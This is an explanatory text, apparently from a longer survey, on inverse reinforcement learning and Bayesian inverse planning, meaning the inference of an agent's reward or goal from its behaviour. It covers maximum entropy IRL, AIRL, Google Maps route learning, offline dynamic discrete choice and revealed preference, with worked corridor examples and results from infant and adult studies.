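The corridor example fails because only an indifferent agent could split its runs 9 to 1 and still be optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to model real driving, where the data are noisy and imperfect, so they assumed that better runs are only more likely. When actions have certain effects, their model is

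P(run) = exp(w·f(run)) / Z

where f(run) is the list of feature totals in the run and Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible run. Of all the distributions over runs with the same average features as the record, this one has the greatest entropy. At the level of single actions, it is the same as Boltzmann choice with the soft Q from the first section.

To fit the weights, the observer repeats three steps:

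1. Work backwards from the ends of the runs to find the soft value of each state under the current weights, and from those the policy. *(This uses the environment.)*
2. Follow that policy forwards to predict the average feature totals. *(This uses the environment.)*
3. Add to each weight a step size times the difference between the demonstrated total and the predicted one.

Rawat and Rust show that this difference is also the gradient of the likelihood. The observer is therefore choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, much as economists do when they fit models of choice.

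In the corridor, keep the penalty of 1 for each step and fit one weight for ending at the apple and one for ending at the pear. Both weights start at 0. The corridor is symmetrical around cell 3, so the untrained model predicts 5 runs in 10 at each end. The demonstrations end at the apple 9 times in 10, so the first gradient is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for the apple and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for the pear. With a step size of 1, the fit continues like this:

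| Update | Apple weight | Pear weight | Predicted share at the apple | Next gradient for the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.69 | +0.21 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.61 | 0.77 | +0.13 |
| Limit | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

The predicted share at the apple is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the apple weight minus the pear weight. This share reaches 0.9 when the gap is ln 9 (about 2.2), and fitting stops there. Weights of 2.2 and 0 would fit equally well, because only the gap affects the prediction.

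The fitted weights also give predictions for runs from other cells. The model predicts that the agent will still go to the apple in 63% of runs from cell 4, where the pear is two steps away and the apple is four. For runs from cell 5, the figure drops to 21%.

The observer needed the corridor's dynamics for all of this, because the record contains the 0.9 but the 0.5 has to be calculated. If the floor sloped so steeply that an agent with no preference would end at the apple 9 times in 10, the first gradient would be zero, and the same record would give no evidence that the agent prefers apples. An observer who can't calculate the prediction has to estimate it another way, such as from rollouts.

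The 2008 model has a flaw when actions have uncertain effects. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 2 or gamble on an even chance of 4 or nothing. The model multiplies the probability of each outcome by the exponential of its reward, which gives the outcome of 4 so much weight that the model predicts the agent will gamble 79% of the time, although the two options are worth the same on average. As Rawat and Rust explain, a 2010 version called maximum causal entropy IRL removes this bias by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, so it predicts 50%.

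A learned reward can also help an observer infer a goal in the everyday sense, such as a driver's destination. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group learned route preferences from over 25 taxi drivers and more than 100,000 miles of driving. The resulting model could predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and, from the first part of a single trip, the destination itself.

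### Learning the reward from rollouts

The observer can add up the probabilities of all possible runs in the corridor, but not those of a robot arm handling objects of unknown weight and friction. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) point out in *Guided Cost Learning* that early methods needed the exact dynamics and a fast way to find the best policy for each candidate reward. Their method instead estimates Z from rollouts and learns a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

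An observer can use rollouts from one policy in place of another's by reweighting them. Suppose the current weights are 0.4 for the apple and −0.4 for the pear, and half of a random walker's runs end at each fruit. The observer multiplies each apple run by exp(0.4), or 1.49, and each pear run by exp(−0.4), or 0.67. The apple's share becomes 1.49 / (1.49 + 0.67), or 0.69, as in the table, and the observer only had to watch where the walker went to calculate it. Route lengths also enter the weighting, but here they affect both fruits equally.

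Reweighting works badly if the walker almost never does what the current reward favours, because a few lucky runs then decide the estimate. Guided cost learning therefore improves the walker as it goes:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens. *(This uses the environment.)*
2. Adjust the cost so that the demonstrations become more probable, with the reweighted rollouts as the comparison.
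3. Improve the policy a little under the new cost, and repeat.

Finn and colleagues tried this on a real two-armed robot. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. After 90 rollouts, the robot had learned to place a plate in a dish rack and succeeded every time, while an earlier sampling method never succeeded. With a cost function the researchers had written by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

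The pouring task gave less encouraging results for inferring a demonstrator's goal. The robot had to pour almonds into a cup placed in new positions. Its policy succeeded 84.7% of the time when it kept updating the cost function while practising with the new position, but only 34% of the time when it had to learn a fresh policy from the finished cost function. The learned cost explained the demonstrations locally but didn't capture what makes pouring succeed in general. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost, but an observer trying to infer the goal needs the cost.

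Their method also builds in an assumption about goals. The cost function is a neural network, which could fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so they penalise cost functions that don't fall steadily along each demonstration. This suits tasks where the agent has to reach a target, but it would bias an observer watching an agent that patrols or wanders.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the classifier idea of GAIL so that it returns a usable reward. In their method, AIRL, the classifier gives the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

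D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

The observer already knows π(a | s), the learner's own policy, so training only has to find f. The learner runs its policy in the environment, retrains the classifier on the new steps, and improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. Only running the policy uses the environment. AIRL's classifier, like GAIL's, ends up at one half everywhere, but this requires exp(f) to equal the demonstrator's policy, so f still contains information about that policy.

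If f can be any function of states and actions, it ends up as log π(a | s) for the demonstrator, which is the same reward that failed when someone reversed the corridor's controls. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

In the corridor, g would hold the reward for being at the apple, and h would hold the advantage of standing in cell 1 over standing in cell 2. The observer keeps g and discards h. g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the effects of actions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

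The researchers tested this by changing the environment after learning the reward. In a maze, they moved the opening in a wall from one side to the other, and only AIRL with a reward that depended only on the state produced policies that consistently reached the goal. In another test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A new policy trained on the AIRL reward made the ant turn around and crawl with its hind legs. This policy scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy copied by GAIL and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward.

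AIRL's guarantee doesn't cover an agent that finds some actions more tiring or expensive than others, because that agent's reward depends on actions as well as states. Rawat and Rust point out that this is the normal case in economics. In a toy environment with 16 states, Fu and colleagues found that a learned reward that depended on actions led to behaviour little better than random once the dynamics had changed. Restricting the reward to states also has a drawback, as it lowered the score from 1,840 to 892 on a simulated running task where the environment stayed the same.

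### The planning problem inside each update

All these procedures adjust a reward, work out how an agent with that reward would behave, and adjust again. Working out the behavior usually takes the most computation. In the standard method for a known environment, each sweep through the states takes a number of operations proportional to |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. If the observer describes a robot by six joint angles and allows ten values for each, there are a million states, and a sweep takes about a trillion operations per action. Working out the behavior takes many sweeps when γ is close to 1, and it must be done again after each adjustment to the reward. A sweep takes far fewer operations if each state leads to only a few others, as in the corridor.

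The observer can save work by ending planning early. Guided cost learning improves the policy only slightly between changes to the reward, because a perfect policy for the current reward would soon be out of date. The observer can also start the learner in states the demonstrator visited, which reduces exploration. Some other methods estimate values from recorded transitions, so they need no new samples. Others train a network on many agents in advance, so that each new agent takes little extra work.

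Planning takes much less computation in some environments than in others. If every action has one certain result and the agent's destination is known, the best policy is to follow a shortest path, which a standard route-finding algorithm can compute quickly.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

Road travel fits this description. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google researchers treat road segments as states and turns as actions. The road graph supplies the dynamics, so they can look up where a turn leads without driving it. The graph has about 200 million states. The researchers trained on 110 million trips and fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters, almost all of which adjust the reward for a single link in the graph.

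The traveller's goal in the everyday sense, the destination, was already known for every trip. The task was to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, road surface and other qualities of a route. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that a reward function suits this task better than a copied policy because a new destination changes only where the trip ends, so the same reward still applies. A policy would have to specify a turn for every combination of location and destination, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of states.

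Even with a known graph, planning across the world at every update was too expensive. The researchers reduced the cost in several ways:

- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each.
- They merged road segments that offer no choice of turn and split up junctions with unusually many exits, which made training 2.7 times faster.
- They started each maximum entropy calculation from the best route to the destination instead of from nothing, which saved 16% of the time.
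- They used the maximum entropy model only for the first few steps away from the recorded route, then switched to the shortest path. With ten such steps, training was 70% faster than with ordinary maximum entropy IRL.

The final model still took 1.4 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines. Worldwide, its best driving route matched the traveller's entire route in 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for the previous method, which combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties. The researchers put the relative improvement at 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers. Results for driving in nine test cities show where the gains came from:

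| How the route was chosen | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Ten-step method, simple linear reward | 45.5% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, richest reward | 50.1% |
| Ten-step method, richest reward | 50.3% |

The richer reward function mattered much more than the choice of IRL algorithm. The researchers suggest that the ten-step method fits slightly better because people plan carefully nearby and roughly further ahead. The evidence for this is weak because the gap between the last two rows is small and the researchers counted results as significant at p < 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05.

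A better match to behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the parameters describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked the best route on one road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This reward improved the suggested routes, but it compensated for an error in the observer's model of the environment and did not reflect a preference for driving through gates.

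The trip data are biased because all the trips came from people using the app's active navigation, which had already suggested a route. Some of the agreement may come from people following that suggestion. The researchers also acknowledge that noisy and poor routes remain in the data and that the model will learn some of them as preferences. Each regional reward pools all the travellers in that region, so the study didn't estimate any individual's preferences. Preferences do seem to vary from place to place, since a reward trained in one region predicted routes less well in others.

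## Inverse reinforcement learning from a fixed record

The Google Maps researchers could look up where every turn leads. An observer who has only a log of behaviour usually can't, and can't run a policy to find out. IRL from such a log is still possible, but the observer needs four things in place of the environment:

- **Coverage.** The log has to contain the actions whose consequences matter, in the states where they matter.
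- **Dynamics.** The observer estimates where each action leads from the recorded steps, or uses a method that does so implicitly.
- **A discount factor.** The observer usually assumes a value.
- **A reference reward.** The observer decides in advance what one particular action is worth in each state.

Coverage and dynamics depend on the data. The discount factor and the reference reward are assumptions, and the observer can't check them with more logged data from the same environment without restricting the reward in some other way.

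### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists worked on inferring goals from a fixed record before computer scientists did. In 1987 John Rust published a model of decisions about when to replace bus engines. The record shows the condition of each bus and whether its engine was replaced, and the economist looks for costs that would make those decisions sensible. Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model, and the bus problem is still their standard test case.

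Rust's method tries out a set of costs, solves the planning problem for them, checks how probable they make the recorded decisions, and adjusts the costs. Maximum entropy IRL has the same structure. Rawat and Rust explain that each planning step in this method takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid repeating the planning. Because choice frequencies already contain information about the agent's values, the observer can estimate the frequencies first and work backwards. This loses some precision, because errors in the frequencies carry over into the result. In 2002 Magnac and Thesmar showed what else the observer has to fix to determine the reward uniquely.

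Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that dynamic discrete choice and entropy-regularised IRL are the same statistical model. The passing tastes of the economists' agent come from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. The IRL agent's preference for randomising is a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice probabilities. If the tastes average zero and their scale matches the weight on entropy, both versions give

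V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where V(s) is the value of being in state s. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 0 and ln 4, which is about 1.39. In both versions the agent takes the better action 80% of the time, and V is ln 5, or 1.61. For the economist, 1.61 is the average of the highest total of Q and taste. In IRL, it is an average Q of 1.11 plus an entropy of 0.50. A record of states and actions can't show whether the agent has hidden tastes or likes to randomise.

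### From choice frequencies to rewards

Hotz and Miller's inversion compares each action with a reference action, a₀:

log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀)

If the agent takes one action four times as often as another, its Q-value is higher by ln 4. This gives only differences between Q-values. To find the values themselves, the observer fixes the reward of the reference action in every state, often at zero. The reward then follows in three steps:

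1. Find the value of each state by solving V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a₀].
2. Find the value of each action from Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s).
3. Subtract the value of what comes next: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a].

E[V(s′) | s, a] is the average value of the next state after taking action a in state s. Step 1 therefore requires the observer to know where the reference action leads, and step 3 requires knowing where the other actions lead.

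Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, and chooses action 1 with probability 0.8. Action 0, the reference action, has reward 0 and returns the agent to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, step 1 gives V = 1.61 + 0.9V, so V is 16.1. Step 2 gives action 1 a value of 16.1 − 0.22, or 15.9. The answer in step 3 depends on what action 1 does. If it returns the agent to the same state, the observer subtracts 0.9 × 16.1 and gets a reward of 1.39. If it ends the run, there is no future value to subtract, so the reward is the full 15.9.

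| What action 1 does | Discount factor | Inferred reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the same state | Any | 1.39 |
| Ends the run | 0.9 | 15.9 |
| Ends the run | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The choice frequencies are the same in all three rows. In each, the agent can end the run now or wait and end it later. A patient agent loses less by waiting than an impatient one does, so it takes a larger reward to explain why the patient agent ends the run 80% of the time.

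The calculation can also magnify small errors. Suppose a short record shows action 0, the reference action, in 15% of steps when the true figure is 20%. If action 1 ends the run and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the inferred reward rises from 15.9 to 18.8. Step 1 divides the logarithm of the reference action's frequency by 1 − γ, which makes an error in that logarithm ten times as large, so a rarely chosen action is a poor reference.

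### The choice of reference reward

Kang calls the reference reward a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because any reference reward allows a perfect fit to the recorded behaviour, but a wrong one can give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

Suppose both actions return the agent to the same state, and the agent actually gets a reward of 1 for action 0 and 2.39 for action 1. It still chooses action 1 in 80% of cases, because only the difference between the rewards affects its choices. An observer who assumes that action 0 has a reward of 0 infers a reward of 1.39 for action 1 and fits the record exactly. Now suppose the environment changes so that action 1 ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, the observer predicts that the agent will choose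 action 1 24% of the time. The agent actually chooses it about once in 2,000 choices, because ending the run would give up the reward of 1 that it could get from action 0 at every later step.

The assumption is easier to defend when one action has an obvious payoff. In the bus model, the reference action is replacing the engine, and the economist specifies its cost in advance. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can stop at any point, which ends the process, and it is reasonable to assume that someone who has stopped gets nothing further from the story.

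Models of this kind have passed some demanding tests. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. An accurate prediction of this sort is better evidence than a good fit to the original record, because the observer would get a good fit with any reference reward.

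### How much data the observer needs

The three steps assume that the observer knows the choice frequencies and dynamics exactly. Lazzati and colleagues calculate how much data is needed to estimate them. Their measure is again the gap between the best possible total reward and the agent's own, which ignores how the agent would rank the options it passed up. If an agent eats a muffin when it could have had cake or soup, rewards of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup give a gap of 0.01. Swapping the rewards for cake and soup leaves the gap unchanged, and the record doesn't show which of those two the agent prefers.

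The observer can estimate the agent's own total reward without needing to know the dynamics, by scoring each recorded run under the candidate reward and averaging the scores. If runs have ten steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, about 900 runs are enough to get within half a point of the true average with 97.5% probability, by a standard inequality for averages.

The best possible total does require the dynamics. An observer who can explore collects new runs to learn them. One who can't has to use a fixed set of runs, which may be the agent's own or may come from some other behaviour in the same environment. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of runs that guarantees an accurate answer grows as follows:

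| Source of the dynamics | To grade one reward | To grade any reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | H³SA / ε² | H³S²A / ε² |
| Fixed record | H⁵ / (ε²d) | H⁴S / (ε²d) |

H is the length of a run, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted error in the gap. The coverage term, d, is the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and time step that the recorded behaviour ever produces. If that combination occurs in one run in 1,000, 1/d is 1,000. The observer needs about 3,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, and many more to learn which states tend to follow it.

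In the best case, the recorded behaviour is spread evenly over all states and actions at every step, so 1/d equals SA, which is 14 in the corridor. A fixed record is then about as good as exploration, except for the extra factors of H. An uneven record can require far more runs. These are worst-case guarantees, so an easy problem may need much less data than the table shows.

### Actions that never appear

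The coverage term excludes combinations that never occur, and a longer record of the same behaviour doesn't help with those. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with two environments that differ only in where one action leads, and the recorded behaviour never includes that action. Under a certain reward, the agent's gap is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, but even infinitely many runs wouldn't distinguish the two.

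The same thing happens in the corridor if the observer has seen only an apple-seeker stepping left from cell 3 to cell 0. With a penalty of 1 per step, the agent's total is −3. If the observer knows nothing about corridors, a step to the right from cell 3 might lead straight to the apple, for a total of −1. The gap for "wants the apple" could then be 0 or as large as 2.

The solution is to report both the smallest and the largest gap consistent with the record. The observer can accept a reward if its largest gap is tolerable and reject it if its smallest gap is too big. If the tolerance falls between the two, the observer can't decide from the record alone.

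This test is very strict when all the data come from one agent that never varies its behaviour. A reward then has a largest gap of zero only if each of the agent's actions earns the highest immediate reward available, which rules out every goal that requires a short-term sacrifice. The observer can allow a larger gap or find a more varied record. Prior knowledge of the dynamics also helps, because it can rule out a jump from cell 3 to the apple.

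### Classification followed by regression

A full table of the dynamics has S²A entries, which is too many to estimate in a large environment. Some recent methods avoid the table by using each recorded next state directly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents a two-stage method called GenPQR. The observer first trains a classifier to predict the agent's action in each state. This is behaviour cloning, and it gives an estimate of log π(a | s). The observer then treats log π as a reward and uses regression on the recorded steps to estimate the discounted total of log π after each action if the agent took the reference action at every later step. When the reference action has a reward of zero, the reward of any other action is its total minus the reference action's total.

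In the one-state example, log π is −0.22 for action 1 and −1.61 for action 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking action 0 forever gives a total of −16.1. If action 1 ends the run, its total is −0.22, which is 15.9 higher. If action 1 returns to the same state, its total is −0.22 − 14.5, which is 1.39 higher. These differences are the same as before, but the observer only had to classify actions and fit a regression.

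GenPQR also works if the observer fixes the average reward across actions in each state, rather than the reward of one reference action. In medicine, for example, historical records may show how well patients in each condition fared on average under standard care, even if they don't show which treatment each patient received. The observer can use that average instead of guessing the reward of any one treatment.

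In tests, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that uses neural networks and depends on one reference action. GenPQR was also more stable when the reference action was rare or there were many actions. In a test with 20 actions, it did even better when it combined the record of behaviour with a separate sample of outcomes.

The method assumes that the agent takes every action with nonzero probability in every state, and that the record covers the states those actions lead to. It also assumes that the agent's choices follow the soft version of Boltzmann rationality. If they don't, the method still returns a reward, but it may not be the agent's. A good fit to the record doesn't show that the choices follow this model, because for any policy that takes every action at least occasionally, there is a reward that explains it.

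### Fitting values in one optimisation

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, combine the two stages into one. They look for the Q-function that minimises the average, over all recorded steps, of

−log π_Q(a | s) + 1[a = a₀] (r(s, a₀) + γ E[V_Q(s′) | s, a₀] − Q(s, a₀))²

Here π_Q and V_Q are the policy and state values that follow from Q. The first term is the loss used in behaviour cloning. The second applies only to steps where the agent took the reference action, and makes the Q-values consistent with that action's known reward. Without the second term, many Q-functions fit equally well. Kang and colleagues conclude that inferring a reward is strictly harder than imitation, because it must satisfy an extra condition.

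The squared term contains an average over possible next states, but each recorded step shows only one. Suppose an action has no reward of its own and leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability. Without discounting, the correct Q-value is 5, but comparing it with the value of the recorded next state gives a squared error of 25 every time. A learner that minimised this error would wrongly move the values of the two states closer together. Kang and colleagues train a second network to predict the average value of the next state, then use it to estimate and subtract the part of the error that comes from chance.

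The method provably converges to the correct Q-values, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps. The proof covers only states that the agent visits, and it requires a known reference reward and a set of candidate functions that includes the right one. In tests on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem and on a variant with a very large number of states, the method matched or outperformed existing ones. Its advantage matters most in large environments, where many standard methods become impractical.

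The simulated agents followed the assumed behavioural model, so these tests show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work with real people.

### Mistaken beliefs and changed environments

Rawat and Rust point out that methods that avoid an explicit model of the dynamics still assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs about where actions lead match what actually happens. Suppose the agent in the one-state example believes that action 1 will end the run, when in fact it returns to the same state. At a discount factor of 0.9, an observer using the recorded next states infers a reward of 1.39, but the reward that explains the agent's choices, given its belief, is 15.9.

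Behaviour alone doesn't generally reveal both an agent's reward and its beliefs. Economists sometimes take the reward as known and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This let them estimate what the servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning.

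The observer may also need a model of the dynamics later. According to Kang and colleagues, an observer who wants to predict how the agent would respond to a new incentive can add the incentive to the inferred reward and run offline reinforcement learning on the same record. But if the change affects where actions lead, the record no longer describes the environment, and the observer has to model the new dynamics.

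### Revealed preference

Some methods need no model of the dynamics, but the observer must know which options the agent could have chosen. Economists have long used this approach to study shopping, where prices and a budget determine what a person can afford. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to signal processing.

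Suppose a shopper makes these purchases on two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | 5 |

On day 1, the shopper could have bought the day 2 basket for 4, so someone who always prefers more fruit must like the day 1 basket better. But on day 2, the day 1 basket would also have cost 4, and the shopper rejected it. No stable preference that favors more fruit over less can explain both choices. If the shopper had bought the two baskets on the opposite days, each would have cost 4 and the other would have been too expensive, so there would be no contradiction.

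Afriat's theorem, from 1967, extends this to any number of purchases. It says that some utility function explains the record if and only if the choices contain no such cycles. An equivalent test is to look for a utility level u and a positive number λ for each purchase that satisfy

uⱼ ≤ uₖ + λₖ pₖ · (xⱼ − xₖ)

for every pair of purchases j and k. Here x is the basket, p is the list of prices, and the dot means that each quantity is multiplied by its price and the results added up. λ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at the time. A linear programming solver can find suitable numbers or show that none exist.

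If the numbers exist, the observer can build a utility function from them and use it to predict future choices. Any increasing transformation of this function fits the observed choices equally well, so it ranks the options but doesn't measure how much more the agent likes one than another. Because the function isn't unique, Krishnamurthy recommends working with the whole set of utility functions that fit.

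This approach has an advantage over the IRL methods above, because it tests whether the agent is maximising anything before estimating what. It also doesn't need a discount factor or a reference reward. But the options have to vary in the right way, because if the prices never change, any purchases that use up the budget will pass the test. The basic version also treats each choice as separate, so it can't describe an agent that accepts a worse option now to reach a better one later. And it allows no errors, so one careless purchase can make the whole record fail. Krishnamurthy also covers a statistical version for noisy observations.

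Krishnamurthy's main example is a radar that adapts to whatever it is tracking. The observer flies a drone through a series of manoeuvres, which serve as the prices, and records how the radar responds. The test then shows whether the responses are consistent with maximising some utility. Because the observer chooses the manoeuvres, this is an experiment, and Krishnamurthy counts it as active learning. But the theorem only needs a record in which the options vary, so an economist can apply it to old shopping data.

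### Observing an agent while it learns

Krishnamurthy also considers an agent that is still improving its behaviour. Many learning systems adjust their settings by estimating the gradient of the reward, which is the direction in which the reward rises fastest and how steeply it rises. If the observer can see the settings the agent tries and its noisy gradient estimates, and there are enough estimates from enough different settings, the observer can reconstruct the reward up to a constant, much as a surveyor could reconstruct a hill from measurements of its slope.

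The observer's algorithm uses Langevin dynamics, in which a point moves uphill along the gradients with random noise added. In the long run, the point spends more time where the reward is higher, so the observer can reconstruct the reward from where the point has been. The method is passive because the agent chooses where to take each measurement, and the observer has to use gradients from nearby settings. The method can also track a reward that changes over time.

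This approach doesn't need the dynamics, but it needs access to the agent's learning process, including its gradients. A log of a trained agent's actions doesn't contain these gradients, and someone watching a stranger in a corridor can't see them either.

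## Inferring a goal by watching: Bayesian inverse planning

A passive observer who knows the dynamics can usually guess a few goals the agent might have, and Bayesian inverse planning needs little more than that. The observer works out how an agent would pursue each goal, then checks which one makes the observed steps most probable.

### The procedure

The observer goes through five steps:

1. List the candidate goals.
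2. Give each goal a prior probability, which says how likely it was before the agent moved.
3. Plan for each goal, to find the value of every action in the states the agent passed through.
4. Turn these values into probabilities with a behavioural model, usually the Boltzmann formula, and multiply together the probabilities of the actions the agent took.
5. Multiply the result for each goal by its prior, then rescale so that the answers add up to 1.

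The answers are called posterior probabilities. In symbols,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

where ∝ means "is proportional to". IRL has to solve a new planning problem after each adjustment to the reward. Here the observer solves one for each goal on the list, and does it on paper or in a computer, without touching the agent's environment.

In the corridor, suppose the apple and the pear each have a prior of one half, and the rationality parameter β is 1. An apple-seeker steps left from cell 3 with probability 0.88 and a pear-seeker with probability 0.12, so one step left gives the apple a posterior of 0.88. After a second step left, the two products are 0.776 and 0.014, and the apple's posterior rises to 0.98. The calculation changes a lot if the observer assumes a more erratic agent:

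| Behaviour | Posterior for the apple, β = 1 | Posterior for the apple, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step left | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Two steps left | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The record is the same in both columns. The observer is nearly certain in one and close to guessing in the other because the columns use different values of β, which isn't in the record. With β = 0.1, the observer would have to see 20 steps to the left to reach 0.98, and the apple is only three steps away.

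The prior also matters, but less as the observer sees more steps. If the observer starts out 90% sure that the agent wants the pear, the posterior probability that the agent wants the apple is 0.45 after one step left and 0.86 after two.

We can also use the posterior to predict the agent's next step. Suppose β = 1, the priors are equal, and the agent has taken one step left. It will step left again with probability 0.88 if it wants the apple and 0.12 if it wants the pear. Weighting these by the posterior gives an overall probability of 0.79 for another step left.

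### From infants to a model

Psychologists described this kind of reasoning before anyone wrote it as a formula. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues ran a habituation study, showing infants the same event until they lost interest and then measuring how long they looked at a new one. They concluded that 12-month-olds interpret movement as the behaviour of a rational agent with a goal. In related experiments, infants who had seen a shape reach something by an efficient route expected it to keep taking the most efficient route after the surroundings changed. The infants could infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two.

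Infants may do this without any idea of what the agent thinks. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the road and the goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions the chicken's mental state. The paper argues that the second kind of explanation develops from the first.

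The first Bayesian models followed the simpler kind of explanation. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used such a model to account for several of the infant findings in broad terms. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), they tested whether the models' numerical predictions matched people's judgements.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which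 of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

The researchers compared the average ratings with three versions of inverse planning. In the first, the agent has a single fixed goal. In the second, it sometimes drops its goal and picks a new one. In the third, it may visit one other place on the way to its final goal. They also tried a shortcut that uses only the latest step and treats whatever the agent has just moved towards as its goal. The table gives the correlation of each with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

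| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The goal so far | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. The goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. The next route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The corridor shows why it helps to let the goal change. Suppose the agent takes two steps left and then two steps right. With a fixed goal, the steps cancel out and the apple's posterior returns to 0.50. If the agent has a 25% chance of picking its goal afresh after each step, the later steps count for more and the apple's posterior falls to 0.10. But an agent that may change its goal at any time is hard to predict, so the changing-goal model did poorly in the third experiment, where people had seen the alien make the same detour from several starting places and expected it to do so again.

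In the first experiment, the shortcut did almost as well as the best version of inverse planning. Most of the difference came from a few animations in which the agent walked around the wall when it could have used the gap. The agent's next steps fit goals A and B equally well, so the shortcut gave them about equal probability. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning gives the same answer because it compares each action with the ones the agent could have taken instead.

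These correlations are impressive, but the researchers chose β to fit the ratings. The best value for the winning version was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest reasons for the variation, including that the instructions in the second experiment may have made the aliens seem more erratic. An observer with no ratings to fit would have had to choose β from a tenfold range. Because the study measured agreement with people rather than accuracy, it is good evidence that people reason somewhat like inverse planners, but it doesn't show how often either would be right about a real agent.

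### What a passive observer still has to know

In inverse planning, the observer plans in a model of the environment instead of running rollouts in the environment itself, so it needs that model. Baker and colleagues gave their programs the maze's dynamics and the penalty for each step. They assumed that the participants had similar knowledge, which is reasonable for a maze. For an unfamiliar machine or a cell under a microscope, the observer would first have to learn the dynamics from data, and a fixed record may leave out states and actions that the model needs to cover.

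The observer's list of goals must also include the true one. Suppose cell 1 has a bench, and the agent has stepped left from cell 3 to cell 2 and then to cell 1. With only the fruits on the list, the apple's posterior is 0.98. If the observer adds the bench and gives all three goals equal priors, the apple's posterior drops to 0.50, because the bench explains both steps just as well. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so one of them can have a high posterior even when the true goal is missing.

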